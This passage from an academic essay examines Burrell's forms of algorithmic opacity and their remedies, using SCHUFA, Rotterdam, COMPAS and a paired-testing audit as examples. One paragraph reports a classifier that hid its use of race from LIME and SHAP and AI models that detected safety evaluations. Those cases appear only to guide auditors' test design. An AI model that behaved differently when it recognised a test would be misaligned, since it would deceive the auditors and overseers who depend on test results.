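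Some critics think Burrell's category of technical illiteracy is too narrow. Larsson and colleagues (2022), in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, say that Burrell mainly means coding, and they use research on literacy to broaden the idea. They also add the law, which has to balance public scrutiny against secrecy for security or competition. Wood and Rebera object that competent people may fail to understand a model simply because it has too many weights to examine. This objection fails because Burrell already includes the problem of quantity in the mismatch between machine and human reasoning.

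The objection that the division leaves things out is harder to answer. A person may not know that anyone used a system, like the Rotterdam residents who couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them. This could be called secrecy, but it needs a different remedy. A right to ask for reasons doesn't help someone who doesn't know there is anything to ask about, so the operator first has to tell her that it used a system.

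The scheme also has no place for data whose origin nobody knows. Rotterdam wasn't hiding the meaning of its language code "0", and training in statistics would not have revealed it. Facchini and Termine deal with this better by treating the training data as something that can be opaque in its own right. They note that the data may be secret or too large to check, or that developers may have transformed them beyond recognition. A system may also have learned in an open environment such as the web, where it is practically impossible to tell afterwards which data influenced it.

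Some systems are too large for any single engineer to understand, even though people wrote them. Creel's example is the climate model, which joins separate models of oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. Programmers get the parts to work together with "kludges", local fixes with no theoretical basis. A bank that connects a scoring model to an address matcher and twenty years of patches may have the same problem. Burrell mentions large systems built by teams, but ties the third form to the way trained models work on data. In the bank's case, the knowledge may be spread among a dozen people, and the bank could recover much of it by bringing them together and writing down what they say.

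### A test for telling the forms apart

We can find out which form is at work by considering one person and one question, such as a customer who wants to know why her score was low. If she receives everything anyone has on record about the system, including the code, weights, data and threshold, whatever becomes clear to her was unclear because of secrecy. If she then also receives all the training in code and statistics she could want, whatever else becomes clear was unclear because of technical illiteracy. What she still doesn't understand may be due to mismatch, unless the missing piece is a fact that nobody recorded.

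The steps have to come in this order, because training wouldn't help her while the bank kept the model secret. A lack of technical skill often goes unnoticed until a model is disclosed.

Disclosure alone would have given most customers only a long list of the weights in SCHUFA's old score. With training, they could have found the criteria that lowered their scores most, and only a few odd weights might still have puzzled them. Understanding the Chicago list would hardly have required training, since its inputs were easy to understand, but the police could not have disclosed the model without the university that held it.

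The same model can be opaque for one question and clear enough for another. Suppose a bank discloses its card fraud model, a neural network with five million weights that reads a customer's last 500 payments. A customer with technical training could rerun it and discover that her payment would have gone through an hour later. She still couldn't say what in the sequence of 500 payments produced the high score, which is an example of mismatch. But she could find out whether the model wrongly blocks foreign customers more often by counting, if she had the bank's records of which payments were fraudulent.

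### Whether each form has its own remedy

The remedies don't match Burrell's forms one to one, because most of them affect more than one form or depend on another remedy.

Disclosure deals only with secrecy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls proprietary secrecy a barrier that "ordinary legal reform can remove". This is right where somebody holds the information, as SCHUFA did, but too optimistic for the many American agencies that had no record of how their programs worked. Disclosing training data can also worsen the problem that Müller describes, since every published record adds to the data that future methods can use.

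Trusted auditors help with both secrecy and technical illiteracy, because they can see protected material and have the skill to read it. The affected person gains a reason to trust or distrust the system, though not necessarily an understanding of it. The auditors would be no better than anyone else at explaining the card fraud network's decision about a single payment, but they could still measure how often the network errs and which people its errors affect.

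Education addresses the lack of technical skill, but it achieves little until the system is disclosed. Interpretable models are meant to address the mismatch between machine and human reasoning, but they also reduce the need for training, since a customer who can add up twelve numbers can use SCHUFA's new table. They don't end secrecy, though. The formula behind COMPAS may have been fairly simple, but Eric Loomis still couldn't see it.

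*Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes eight sources of opacity, grouped as architectural, analytical and socio-technical, and suggests how to address each. An engineer with access to the system may well prefer this longer list. But a refused applicant usually can't tell which of the eight sources is responsible. Burrell's three forms are more useful to her, or to a legislator, mainly because they help rule out unsuitable remedies. For example, a disclosure law can reduce secrecy without making a neural network intelligible.

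### Testing a system from outside

Outside testing doesn't belong to any one form, because the tester needs neither the code nor an understanding of the calculation. Christian Sandvig and colleagues (2014) adapted it from studies of housing discrimination, in which a Black tester and a white tester with matching incomes ask about the same flat. They described five designs for online platforms. One requires opening the system to read its code. In the other four, researchers work from outside by questioning users about their experience, sending the system many automated queries, running programs that pose as users, or recruiting a crowd of real people as testers.

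Suppose researchers send a lender's website 1,000 pairs of requests for a loan quote. The two requests in each pair are identical except that one comes from "Peter" and the other from "Anna". In 915 pairs the site treats both alike. In 60 it makes an offer only to Peter, and in 25 only to Anna. If the name made no difference, the 85 unequal pairs should split roughly evenly, like 85 tosses of a coin. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 25 would happen by chance only about twice in 10,000 tries. The researchers therefore have strong evidence that the name matters, without having seen any of the model's weights.

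They haven't learned why, because the site might use sex directly or might use first names as a sign of age. Nor do they know whether it makes more mistakes about women, since the applicants were invented and there are no repayments to check. The result also covers only what they tried, which didn't include surnames or postcodes. Abiri separates the opacity of individual decisions from the opacity of a system's general rules, and this kind of test mostly addresses the rules, so a real applicant called Anna who was refused still doesn't know whether her name was the reason.

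Many of the systems that matter most are hard to test this way. An invented person has no credit file, so a lender that checks one will reject her or ask for more documents. Real volunteers have files, but no two files differ in only one fact. Researchers couldn't submit test applications for the Chicago police's list, because people didn't apply to be on it. Some platforms' terms of use prohibit automated queries or false accounts, so researchers who use them can face legal action.

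Test results also go out of date. Wood and Rebera point out that developers may retrain a model within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. A system may also behave differently when someone tests it, like the classifier that hid its use of race from LIME and SHAP by recognising their made-up cases. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports research in which leading AI models detected safety evaluations with an accuracy approaching 80 per cent, and warns that even full access to the weights may not reveal how such a model will behave in use. A credit scorecard can't behave differently under test unless somebody designs it to, but a large language model might. Testers of language models used for decisions should therefore make their cases look as much like ordinary ones as they can.

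### Seeing a system and controlling it

Every remedy so far aims to let somebody see or understand more. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, criticise the assumption that this is enough. They write that people sometimes equate seeing a system with "being able to know how it works and govern it". Among the ten limits of transparency they set out, information does little for people who have no power to act on it. Disclosure can also expose people to harm, and it describes a system at one moment when the system may keep changing. They want critics to examine the whole system, including the institutions and people around the model as well as the code.

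The two-step test reveals the gap between seeing and understanding, but the gap between understanding and control would remain even if someone passed both steps. A SCHUFA customer who knows that moving house lowered her score by 94 points fully understands that part of her score. However, she can recover the points only by staying at the new address for years.

Disclosure can still be useful despite Ananny and Crawford's argument. The journalists in Rotterdam needed the model file to show that being a woman raised a person's score. But people can sometimes control a system without first understanding it. The court in The Hague ruled against the law behind SyRI without ever seeing the model.
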